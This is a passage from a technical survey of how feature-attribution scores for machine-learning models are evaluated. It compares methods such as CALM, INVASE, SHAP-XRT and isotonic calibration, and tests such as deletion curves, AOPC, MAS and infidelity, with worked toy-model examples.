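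Kim and colleagues tested the maps on photographs of 200 bird species with annotated body parts. For 191 pairs of species that differ in at most three parts, they subtracted one species' map from the other's and measured how well the largest differences picked out the differing parts. Mean average precision was 34.3 percent for CALM with EM, 29.6 for CAM, 27.3 for CALM with marginal likelihood and 15.7 for integrated gradients. Blurring the highest-scoring pixels also reduced accuracy more with CALM than with the other methods on the birds and on a set of everyday objects. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the EM version had a smaller lead. With EM, the new layers lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74.5 to 70.4 percent but raised it slightly on the birds.

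These are good results, but both tests use only the order of the scores or of the differences between two maps. Neither checks whether a score of 0.6 corresponds to a frequency of 60 percent. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls CALM's map "well-calibrated" because it lies between 0 and 1 and has a probabilistic interpretation, but this is a weaker property than calibration. A daily forecast of a 90 percent chance of rain in a desert would meet both conditions and still be badly calibrated. CALM's scores can't be compared with frequencies at all, because nobody observes z. The comparison would require collecting the locations with scores near 0.6 and counting how often the cue was there.

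Only the sum of the scores can be checked against labeled data, because the sum is a class probability. In the two-location example, swapping the locations gives scores of 0.06 and 0.63 instead of 0.63 and 0.06. The total is still 0.69, so the image's label fits both maps equally well. Training on many images narrows the range of possible maps, but the two versions of CALM still differed by seven points on the birds despite using the same formula.

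The bird annotations mark where two species differ, but the network may rely on something else, such as a spurious correlation with the background, so the annotations can't be used as z. For this reason, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that the bird test doesn't measure whether a map is faithful to the network. The book also questions subtracting one map from another, because their totals differ. If the network gives one species a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.1, a region that holds half of each map's total has scores of 0.40 and 0.05. The difference is 0.35, although the region has the same relative importance for both species.

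### Selectors and masks

Another group of methods trains a second network, called a selector, to choose which features of an input to keep. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, analyse two popular examples, L2X and INVASE. INVASE's selector outputs a probability πᵢ for each feature, and a random draw keeps feature i with that probability. A predictor network then has to predict the label from the kept features alone. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

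E[log q(y | kept features) − λ · (number of kept features)]

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct label and λ is a penalty for each feature kept. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, show that L2X, INVASE and several related methods are versions of one statistical model with a hidden variable Zᵢ, which is 1 when the selector keeps feature i and 0 otherwise. The importance score is the average of Zᵢ, which for INVASE is simply πᵢ.

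The score πᵢ is the probability that a draw keeps feature i, which anyone can check by running the selector. If πᵢ is 0.8, about 800 of 1,000 draws will keep the feature. Even an untrained selector would show this agreement, because the computer uses πᵢ to make the draws. The agreement is therefore not evidence about the feature's effect on a prediction.

The value of πᵢ can also be an artifact of training. If the predictor and the other selection probabilities are fixed, the objective for a given input is linear in πᵢ, so the best value is 0 or 1. For example, if a feature raises the expected log-probability of the label by 0.2, πᵢ should be 1 when λ is 0.1 and 0 when λ is 0.3. A score of 0.8 may therefore only mean that training stopped early or that the selector could not distinguish this input from others.

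L2X draws from a set of weights a fixed number of times, k, and, according to Senetaire and colleagues, ranks features by those weights. A feature's weight differs from the probability that L2X keeps it. Ignoring a smoothing step that L2X needs for training, a feature with weight w appears at least once in k draws with probability 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ, which is 0.76 when w is 0.3 and k is 4.

Jethani and colleagues found a more serious problem when they trained L2X to keep a single pixel of each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor still identified the digit with 96 percent accuracy, though one pixel can't contain that much information about it. Because the selector and predictor train together, the selector can classify the digit itself and encode the answer in its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues also prove that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many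 features as classes, the best solution under a penalty like INVASE's keeps at most one feature.

The selector can also leave out features that matter in every case. Jethani and colleagues describe a hospital where a blood test for heart injury determines whether doctors should look at cardiac imaging or a chest X-ray. The selector can use the blood test to choose the relevant scan, then pass only that scan to the predictor. The predictor can infer the blood test result from which scan it receives, so the blood test may get a selection probability near zero. Their method, REAL-X, avoids this problem by scoring each selection with an estimate of how well the selected features alone predict the label in the real data.

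*Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats INVASE's predictor as the model that the scores explain, because the predictor learns from the true labels and not from the outputs of an existing classifier.

Methods for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules as nodes joined by edges, often give each edge a mask value between 0 and 1. *GNNExplainer* (2019) starts from a distribution in which each edge has its own probability of belonging to the explanation, but in practice the method multiplies edges by their mask values and then discards those with low values. Multiplying an edge by 0.8 weakens its signal on every run, whereas including it with probability 0.8 transmits the full signal on 80 percent of runs. If the next layer responds to any signal above half strength, it will respond to the weakened edge every time but to the randomly included edge only 80 percent of the time.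 *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) reports that explainers of this kind finish by keeping the k edges with the highest values, so the final step uses the mask values only to rank edges.

*BetaExplainer* (Sloneker, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes its edge mask as a "probabilistic importance score". The method fits a probability distribution to each edge's mask value, so that the network's output on the masked graph resembles its output on the full graph. It was more faithful than existing methods on five of the seven simulated datasets used to evaluate it. Because the important edges in these datasets are known, one could check whether 80 percent of the edges with a score of 0.8 are important. The evaluation used accuracy, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) and a measure of unfaithfulness, which do not test this.

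### Necessity and sufficiency

Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency refer to what the model itself does, so anyone who can run the model can check them. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines them for a condition such as "feature i is present" and an output y:

sufficiency = P(model outputs y | condition holds)

necessity = P(condition holds | model outputs y)

The paper compares them to precision and recall, treating the condition as a classifier that predicts the model's output. In the toy model, suppose each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, and the label is "dog" when f is above 0.35. This happens when a is present or b and c both are.

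| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency for "dog" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Necessity for "dog" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Masking it alone changes the label of the full input | No | No | No |

These are real probabilities, but they are easy to misread. The sufficiency of 0.75 for b is only 12.5 percentage points above the share of all inputs that are dogs, which is 62.5 percent. It also depends on the set of cases, and would be 0.99 if each feature were present 90 percent of the time. Although a has a necessity of 0.80, masking it in the full input leaves the label unchanged, because b and c together are enough.

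Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define necessity in a way closer to masking, as how often the predicted class changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) combines necessity and sufficiency in a single probability. It counts a prediction as changed when it moves by more than a chosen amount c, and considers both whether perturbing a set of features changes the prediction and whether perturbing the other features leaves it unchanged. Because c helps define the event, scores computed with different values of c aren't comparable.

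Mothilal and colleagues applied their definition to features that LIME and SHAP rank highly. For 200 cases from each of three datasets on income and credit, they let a search algorithm change only the first, second or third most important feature and recorded how often it found a value that changed the predicted class. On German credit data with 20 features, the success rate was never above 50 percent and often below 30. Changing the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time. The order of the scores was more reliable, since features with higher scores usually had higher success rates. Exceptions included a hospital dataset with over 200 features, where changing LIME's third most important feature worked more often than changing its first.

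These rates depend partly on how many alternative inputs the search has to find. On one loan dataset, changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough when the algorithm had to find one, but the rate dropped quickly when it had to find several different ones. The top feature there was usually a loan grade with only seven levels, which left few alternatives.

The table summarises which events can be observed.

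| Score | Formula | Event | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | p(y, z \| x) | The cue is at z and the class is y | Only the class |
| INVASE selector | πᵢ | The random draw keeps feature i | Yes, but it concerns the selector |
| Graph mask | Learned value from 0 to 1 | The edge belongs to the explanation | Only where the important edges are known |
| Sufficiency | P(output y \| condition) | The model outputs y | Yes |
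| Necessity | P(condition \| output y) | The condition holds | Yes |
| Single-feature necessity | P(class changes \| only feature i changes) | The predicted class changes | Yes |

### Shapley values and p-values

*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects Shapley values to a different kind of probability, the p-value of a significance test. In its example, a patient's age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, and a clinician needs to know which are important. Reporting only the highest value might leave out something that matters, while reporting every positive value would tell the clinician very little.

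The SHAP-XRT test concerns one feature j and one set C of other features. Its null hypothesis is that, with the features in C fixed at the patient's values, also fixing j makes no difference to the distribution of the model's output:

f(x_C, x_j, random rest) has the same distribution as f(x_C, random rest)

The random values come from their conditional distribution given the fixed ones. The test draws one or more inputs with j fixed and computes a statistic t from the outputs, such as their mean. It then repeats the calculation K times with j random. The p-value is

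p = (1 + number of the K repeats with a statistic of at least t) / (K + 1)

If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value will be 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time. The test is one-sided and detects features that raise the output. To find features that lower it, one can run the test on 1 − f.

A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, one for each set C. Write γ for the contribution of j to C, meaning the expected rise in output from fixing j as well. Teneggi and colleagues prove that, for a model with outputs between 0 and 1 and a statistic based on a single draw, γ limits the expected p-value. For large K, the limits are

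expected p ≤ 1 − γ

expected p ≥ γ², if γ is negative

With a significance level of α, this leads to three cases:

| Contribution | For α = 0.05 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| γ > 1 − α | Above 0.95 | One can expect to reject the null hypothesis |
| −√α ≤ γ ≤ 1 − α | From −0.22 to 0.95 | The contribution alone doesn't settle the matter |
| γ < −√α | Below −0.22 | One should not expect to reject it |

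In practice, most contributions will belong to the middle row. The Shapley value sets an upper limit on the expected p-value of a combined test of whether j matters given at least one set C. For large K, this limit is 2(1 − Shapley value), so it gives reason to expect a significant result at the 0.05 level only if the Shapley value is at least 0.975. For the patient's weight, the limit is 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. Any of the four features might still be significant, but someone would have to run the tests to find out.

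1 − p is also not the probability that a feature matters. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the feature doesn't matter. The probability that the feature does matter also depends on how common such features are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 features matter, and a test at the 5 percent level detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. Then 80 of the 125 significant features matter, which is 64 percent rather than 95 percent.

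The p-value also changes with the amount of computation, even when the feature's effect stays the same. Suppose each feature in the toy model is present half the time, and we test a with b and c fixed as present. The output is always 0.8 when a is fixed as present, and equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4 when a is random. With single draws and 999 repeats, the expected p-value is about 0.50, because about half of the repeats match the original statistic. With the mean of ten draws, it is about 0.002, because on average only one repeat in 1,024 has a present in all ten.

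### Comparing scores with label changes

Researchers can test whether an ordinary attribution score works as a probability by choosing an event and counting how often it occurs among features with similar scores. No published study appears to have compared scores with event frequencies in each bin and then fitted a function that converts scores to probabilities. Mothilal and colleagues come closest, but they grouped features by rank rather than by score. The following procedure combines standard techniques and uses invented figures.

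A feature's score might be read as the probability that masking that feature alone, with a specified replacement value, changes the model's predicted class. To test this reading, one can score the features of a large set of inputs, mask each feature alone and record whether the class changes. One can then group the features by score and compare the average score in each group with the frequency of class changes. Plotting this comparison gives a reliability diagram with class changes in place of correct predictions.

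| Score near | Features | Class changes | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 140 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 120 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 620 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

These scores are much too high when read as probabilities of a class change, with an expected calibration error of 0.27. The frequency of 0.62 in the last row would have a margin of error of about 0.03 if the 1,000 features were independent. The true margin is probably wider because features from the same image are not independent, and an image near the decision boundary may have many features that can change its class. It is therefore safer to count images than features when deciding how much data to collect.

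There is no reason to expect scores designed for another purpose to match probabilities any better. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and an input where both features are 1. Replacing x₁ with a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 changes the output 89 percent of the time, and replacing x₂ in the same way changes it 50 percent of the time. Scores equal to the coefficients, 0.45 and 0.1, would rank the features correctly but would not equal these probabilities or have the same ratio.

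### Turning a score into a probability

If the order of the scores is roughly right, an increasing function can convert them into probabilities. The usual choice is isotonic regression, which people have used since 2002 to calibrate classifiers, as *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) recounts. Let sᵢ be the score of feature i, and let eᵢ be 1 if masking it changed the class and 0 if not. Isotonic regression finds the function m that minimises

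Σ (m(sᵢ) − eᵢ)², where m never decreases

The pool adjacent violators algorithm solves this by merging neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order. In the table, the frequency falls from 0.14 to 0.12 between scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so the algorithm merges these two groups and gives both the combined frequency of 260 / 2,000 = 0.13. The resulting map takes a score of 0.2 to 0.03, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.13, and a score of 0.8 to 0.62.

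The map never reverses the order of two features, though it can create ties, as it does here for 0.4 and 0.6. A strictly increasing curve, such as a logistic one, would avoid ties but assumes a particular shape. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out that isotonic regression needs no such assumption but is more prone to overfitting when data are scarce. The original scores don't have to lie between 0 and 1, but they must be on the same scale for every input, which rules out min-max scaling of each image separately.

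The map has to be fitted on data not used to train the model, and its calibration has to be checked on further data. For images, this means keeping all the features of one image in the same set. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that, with n fresh and independent cases, the calibration error shrinks to zero at a rate of at least n^(−1/6) · √(log n). Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes 64 times as much data, although the actual error may fall faster.

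If the scores were unrelated to class changes, isotonic regression would give nearly every feature the overall frequency, 910 / 4,000 = 0.23 in the table. The map would be calibrated but useless for choosing between features. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) makes the general point that isotonic calibration relies on the original predictions being in the same order as the true averages.

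The resulting probability is valid only for the event, model and kind of data used to fit the map. Replacing grey patches with blurred ones changes the event, and retraining the model can change both the scores and the frequencies. Even on the original data, 0.62 is an average over different kinds of input. The frequency might be 0.90 for images near the decision boundary and 0.34 for an equal number of images that the model classifies confidently. Fitting separate maps for confident and borderline predictions would help, but two features with the same score could then have different probabilities, and features from different images might rank differently by probability than by score.

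With a fixed replacement, masking one feature of one image and running the model once shows whether the class changes, so the map is unnecessary. It helps when there are too many features to mask individually, or when the replacement is random and each feature would need many runs.

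## Testing the order of scores and testing their size

After choosing a reference effect, a researcher can measure it and compare it with the scores. Most published tests do not make that comparison. They use the scores to decide which features to mask first, then judge the scores by how the model's output changes. These are ranking tests, because only the order of the scores can affect the result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight common criteria in one mathematical form. Only two of them, infidelity and faithfulness correlation, use the values of the scores. The other six use a selected or top-ranked set of features.

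### Deletion and insertion curves

The best-known ranking tests are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed for images in 2018. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, the deletion test works like this:

1. Sort the areas of the image from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Mask the area with the highest score, run the model, and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
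3. Mask the next area as well, and continue until the whole image is masked.
4. Plot the output against the share of the image masked, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means masking the top-ranked parts quickly lowered the output. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores its parts in the same order, so for this test a large area is good.

In the toy model f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3bc, deleting a, then b, then c gives outputs of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.20. Deleting b and c before a gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.37. The first order is better because its average is lower, and it matches the order of the Shapley values (0.40, 0.15, 0.15).

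Neither test depends on the size of the scores. To prove this, suppose we replace every score sᵢ with g(sᵢ), where g is any strictly increasing function. Since g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ > sⱼ, the features sort into the same order. Tied scores stay tied, and software breaks ties by some fixed rule such as position. The test therefore masks the same features at every step, so the model receives the same input and produces the same output. The curve consists only of these outputs, so the area under it can't change.

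Such functions include adding a constant, g(s) = s + c, doubling every score, and squaring scores that are all positive. The Shapley values therefore get the same result as (0.44, 0.19, 0.19) or (1000, 1, 1). Walker and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, where adding even half the maximum score to every score did not change the results.

Ranking tests are still used, for training as well as evaluation. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to produce scores by directly optimising the area under the insertion curve. Their formula for this area uses the scores only to order the features. Training adds random noise to the scores before picking the top features, so the gaps between scores matter at that stage. But a wider gap only makes it more certain that one feature will come before another, and it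 need not match the difference in their effects.

### Comparing results across models

A ranking test can compare two attribution methods on the same model. Comparing two models is riskier, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) showed in *Normalized AOPC*. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is a variant of the deletion test that averages the drops in output:

AOPC = (1/N) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x with the top k features masked)], for k from 1 to N

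Higher is better here. Edin and colleagues take two linear models with four features, all of them present:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

The correct scores are the coefficients. For f₁, masking the features in order of these scores gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and an AOPC of 0.75. For f₂, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the AOPC is 0.90. Both sets of scores are correct, but the second gets a higher AOPC because f₂ relies mostly on one feature.

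Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of the features could achieve for the given model and input, and rescale:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models then score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying all N! orders, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the few most promising. The search took about a minute for a 100-word text with BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters.

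The limits varied widely. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one text classifier and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 would be near the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods within a model. Across five datasets and two versions of the test, the rank correlation between raw and normalised results ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and from 0.25 to 1.0 for models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw values across models, and those conclusions need rechecking.

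Normalised AOPC still tests the order of scores, not their size. In the toy model, the limits are 0.43 and 0.60, and any scores that rank feature *a* first reach the upper limit. A normalised AOPC of 1 means that no other order would give a higher AOPC.

### Retraining and known answers

Hooker and colleagues introduced a ranking test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in 2019 because models may react strangely to masked inputs. The test removes the top-scoring features from every input in the dataset, retrains the model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random scores in this test.

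Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that this verdict was partly an artifact of ROAR removing the highest scores first, which leaves features with strongly negative scores in the data. These features are often informative. A patch of an image may count against one class because it is better evidence for a similar one, and a retrained model can learn to use it. In an example with integrated gradients and 90 percent of features removed, retraining on the highest-scoring features gave an accuracy over 20 percent higher than retraining on what ROAR left behind, so the method had found useful features despite its poor ROAR result.

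Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top features instead of removing them, or ranking features by absolute score. With the second option, adding a constant to every score can now change the result. For example, adding 0.3 to scores of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.7, 0 and 0.4, so the feature that had the second-largest absolute score now has the smallest. However, the test still uses only the order of the absolute scores.

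When researchers know which features matter, for instance because they planted them, they often report the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. Increasing transformations of the scores also leave the AUROC unchanged, so it can be 1 even if relevant features score 0.51 and irrelevant ones 0.50.

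### Correlating scores with successive drops

Gomez and colleagues proposed Deletion Correlation and Insertion Correlation to make up for what the area under the curve leaves out. Both follow the same masking steps as before but record the change in output at each step:

Deletion Correlation = corr(sₖ, vₖ), where vₖ is the drop in output on masking area k after all higher-scoring areas

Insertion Correlation measures the correlation between the scores and the rises in output as the blurred image becomes sharp. In the toy model, the successive drops of 0.40, 0.30 and 0 have a correlation of 0.69 with the Shapley values.

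The 2022 experiments used a ResNet50 classifier and photographs of 200 bird species from the CUB-200 dataset. For five methods that explain an already trained network, Deletion Correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, and Insertion Correlation from −0.12 to −0.04. Larger scores therefore tended to go with larger drops during deletion, but the size of a score was essentially unrelated to the rise during insertion. One possible reason is that sharpening a single patch of a blurred picture rarely has much effect until other patches are sharp too, just as b has no effect in the toy model without c.

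RISE, which averages the outputs for many random masks, had the highest Deletion Correlation of the five methods but ranked fourth by area under the deletion curve. Gomez and colleagues didn't conclude that the methods were bad, because nobody had designed them with this property in mind.

The main weakness of both measures is that multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the correlation. Gomez and colleagues define a perfectly calibrated map by the ratios of its scores. Adding a constant changes those ratios, but their measure can't detect the change.

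### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Walker and colleagues designed Magnitude Aligned Scoring, or MAS, to catch an added constant. It runs the insertion test and tracks two curves. One is the model's output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other is the share of the map's total absolute score that belongs to the features restored so far:

shareₖ = (|s₁| + … + |sₖ|) / (|s₁| + … + |s_N|)

penalty = average over steps of |rescaled outputₖ − shareₖ|

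MAS for insertion = average rescaled output − penalty

For deletion, where lower is better, the penalty is added and the share curve runs from 1 down to 0. The penalty is zero only if each feature's share of the total score equals its share of the total rise in output when it is added. The reference effect in MAS is therefore the rise in output from adding a feature after all higher-scoring ones.

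The paper's main example shows two maps of a photograph that the model labels "warplane". The map from left integrated gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, has scores scattered across the background. The map from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, looks much cleaner.

| Map | Average output | Penalty | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
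| Left integrated gradients | 0.992 | 0.183 | 0.809 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.975 | 0.067 | 0.908 |

The noisy map ranks slightly higher on the ordinary insertion test. With the penalty, it ranks lower, because its many small background scores add up to a large share of the total even though the background contributes little to the output.

In the toy model, restoring a, b and c in turn gives rescaled outputs of 0.57, 0.57 and 1, which average 0.71. The Shapley values have cumulative shares of 0.57, 0.79 and 1, which gives them a penalty of 0.07. Scores of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the drops from masking each feature alone, receive a penalty of 0.10. These scores are exactly right for single masking, but MAS penalizes them because it compares their cumulative shares with the outputs from restoring the features in turn.

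MAS has three other limitations. Dividing by the total makes it insensitive to scale, so it can support claims about ratios but not amounts. Because it uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish a feature that raises the output from one that lowers it. The rescaling also keeps the output curve from falling during insertion, which hides any feature that lowers the output when inserted.

Walker and colleagues also tested whether MAS ranks attribution methods the same way from image to image. MAS was more consistent than the older tests in 11 of 12 comparisons. Consistency is useful in a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the rankings are accurate, because a test that always favoured the least noisy map would be perfectly consistent regardless of how the model worked.

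### Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation

Other tests mask several features at once and compare the drop with the sum of their scores. Ancona and colleagues say that a method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ scores in S = f(x) − f(x with S masked)

When n is the total number of features, this property is completeness. When n = 1, it requires each score to equal the drop in output from masking that feature alone. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they studied, which include gradient × input, integrated gradients and single-feature masking, can satisfy it for every n unless the model behaves linearly. Edin and colleagues give a short example of why. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present, and both are present, masking one doesn't change the output, so n = 1 requires both scores to be 0. Masking both lowers the output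 by 1, so n = 2 requires the scores to add up to 1.

Since no method can pass the exact test, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each came. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and computed the correlation between the sums of scores and the drops in output, then averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs. Single-feature masking did best for small sets and got steadily worse as n grew. Integrated gradients better captured the joint effect of many features. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

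Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, is nearly the same measure with a choice of baseline:

faithfulness = corr(Σ scores in S, f(x) − f(x with S masked)), over random sets S of one fixed size

Faithfulness correlation takes random sets of n features and correlates the sum of each set's scores with the drop in the model's output when those features are replaced by baseline values. Bhatt and colleagues introduce it with the requirement that the drop be proportional to the sum, but a correlation doesn't test proportionality. Adding a constant c to every score adds n · c to every sum, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Drawing sets of different sizes would make an added constant detectable, because the sums of larger sets would shift by more. Doubling every score would still be undetectable, because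 it doesn't change the correlation even when the sets differ in size.

The toy model shows that scores can correlate perfectly with drops and still misstate the size of the differences between them. With n = 1, the Shapley values are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.15, and the corresponding drops are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. With n = 2, the summed Shapley values for {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.30, and the drops are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30. The correlation is 1 in both cases, but the line through the points has a slope of 0.4 for n = 1 and 1.6 for n = 2. The same scores therefore exaggerate the differences between single features and understate the differences between pairs.

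### Infidelity

Infidelity replaces the correlation with a squared error. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a random change I to the input as

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where φ is the vector of scores, expressed per unit of change in each feature. If features are either present or absent, I · φ is the sum of the scores of the masked ones. Lower is better, and scores that are ten times too large get a very bad result. Of the published tests described here, this is the only one whose definition penalises every kind of error in size.

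The result depends heavily on how one draws I. In the toy model, masking one feature at a time gives the Shapley values an infidelity of 0.015 and the single-masking drops an infidelity of 0. Masking two at a time gives 0.015 and 0.030, respectively, which reverses the order. Yeh and colleagues prove that the scores with the lowest infidelity depend on the changes made to the input. For very small changes to one feature, these scores are the gradient. For the removal of one feature at a time, they correspond to the single-masking drops, and for the removal of sets of features drawn with suitable weights, they correspond to Shapley values. Each of these methods therefore has the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes, so reporting that a method has low infidelity is informative only if one also specifies the changes.

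Before computing infidelity, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each set of scores by whichever constant gave the best fit, a step described in their appendix. This allows a fair comparison between methods whose scores have different scales, but it removes any penalty for a wrong overall scale. The published values therefore measure only how well the scores would predict effects after the best rescaling. A test of the scores' size has to omit this step.

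Infidelity is also measured in squared units of the output, so it is hard to compare across models. In these experiments, integrated gradients had an infidelity of 16.03 on one image dataset and 0.24 on another. Readers also can't tell from a single total whether the scores are too large, too small or merely scattered.

A cruder check on the size of the scores uses completeness. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its catalogue of evaluation metrics that one can report the relative gap between the sum of the scores and the total change in output. For the output drops from masking one feature at a time in the toy model, the gap is 43 percent. Like completeness, this check does not test how the total is divided among the features.

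### Scores as probabilities of keeping a word

Some recent tests for language models use the scores themselves to control the masking. Soft-NS keeps a word with a score of 0.8 in the input with probability 0.8, and the model's next-word predictions should change as little as possible. Soft-NC removes the same word with probability 0.8, and the predictions should change a lot. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that methods with different average scores keep different numbers of words. A method with higher scores keeps more words under Soft-NS and removes more under Soft-NC, which alone can improve its result.

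Huang and Chan correct the scores by raising them all to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals the same target for every method. They then repeat the test with different targets. They say that methods which do well will produce "well-calibrated probabilities of importance", but the correction makes this claim hard to support. If one method outputs s and another outputs s², the exponent for the second is half as large, so their corrected scores are identical. Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore perform as well as 0.64 and 0.16, although the ratio is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. The test uses more than the order of the scores, but it can't confirm a ratio or a probability.

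### Which errors each test can detect

The table shows what happens to each test when someone alters a set of scores.

| Test | All scores doubled | Constant added to all | Sign of one score reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, insertion, AOPC, AUROC | Same result | Same result | Can change |
| Remove-and-retrain, highest first | Same result | Same result | Can change |
| Deletion and Insertion Correlation | Same result | Same result | Can change |
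| Magnitude Aligned Scoring | Same result | Can change | Same result |
| Sensitivity-n as a correlation, faithfulness correlation | Same result | Same result | Can change |
| Infidelity after rescaling | Same result | Can change | Can change |
| Infidelity as defined | Can change | Can change | Can change |

These tests often disagree. Suppose one method gives the toy features scores of (4.0, 3.0, 3.0) and another gives (0.28, 0.30, 0.30). The first does better on the deletion test because it has the right order. The second, with a largest error of only 0.12, does much better on infidelity with single masking. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between infidelity and two common ranking criteria, and between those two criteria. They argue that neither result is a mistake, since each criterion checks a different claim about the model. In their view, the choice of criterion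 should depend on what the explanation is for.

Shanklin and colleagues discuss a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to list when the bank declines a loan. The procedure picks the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the list with the highest weighted faithfulness correlation, where each factor counts only as listed or not listed. The notice sent to the applicant contains no numbers, so it does not matter that the correlation misses errors of scale. The same test would be inadequate if the bank also told the applicant that missed payments accounted for 60 percent of the decision.

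### Why correlation is not calibration

Fitting a straight line to reference effects plotted against scores makes the problem with correlation explicit. If r is the correlation, the line has

slope = r · (standard deviation of effects) / (standard deviation of scores)

intercept = average effect − slope · average score

Calibrated scores have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The correlation determines only the first factor of the slope, so even r = 1 allows any positive slope and any intercept. The next table compares the toy model's Shapley values with three reference effects.

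| Reference effect | a | b | c | Correlation | Slope | Intercept | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from masking each feature alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Rise from adding each feature alone | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.6 | −0.24 | 0.10 |
| Successive drops in the order a, b, c | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the correlation is 1 even though the sizes of the scores are badly wrong. Because b and c are tied, the points occupy only two positions, so a perfect correlation is easy to get here, but the formula for the slope holds for any number of features.

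The last row, by contrast, has the lowest correlation of the three, but its slope and intercept are exactly right because the scores for b and c, though each wrong, are right on average. A Shapley value is the average of successive drops over all orders, and the drops of 0.30 and 0 for b and c happen to average 0.15.

The mean absolute error is 0.10 in every row, so it can't distinguish these cases either. The difference matters because in the first case, the drops for this input can be computed exactly as 0.24 + 0.4 · score. In the last, no function of the score can give every drop exactly, because b and c have the same score but different drops.

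### A procedure for testing size

None of the published tests reports the slope, the intercept and the scatter separately. The following procedure does, using only standard statistics.

1. **Choose the reference effect.** Specify the replacement value, how many features to mask at once, and whether to measure probability or log-odds.
2. **Set aside inputs.** They should play no part in training the model, choosing the attribution method or tuning its settings.
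3. **Compute the scores and keep them raw.** Scaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 would destroy the information under test.
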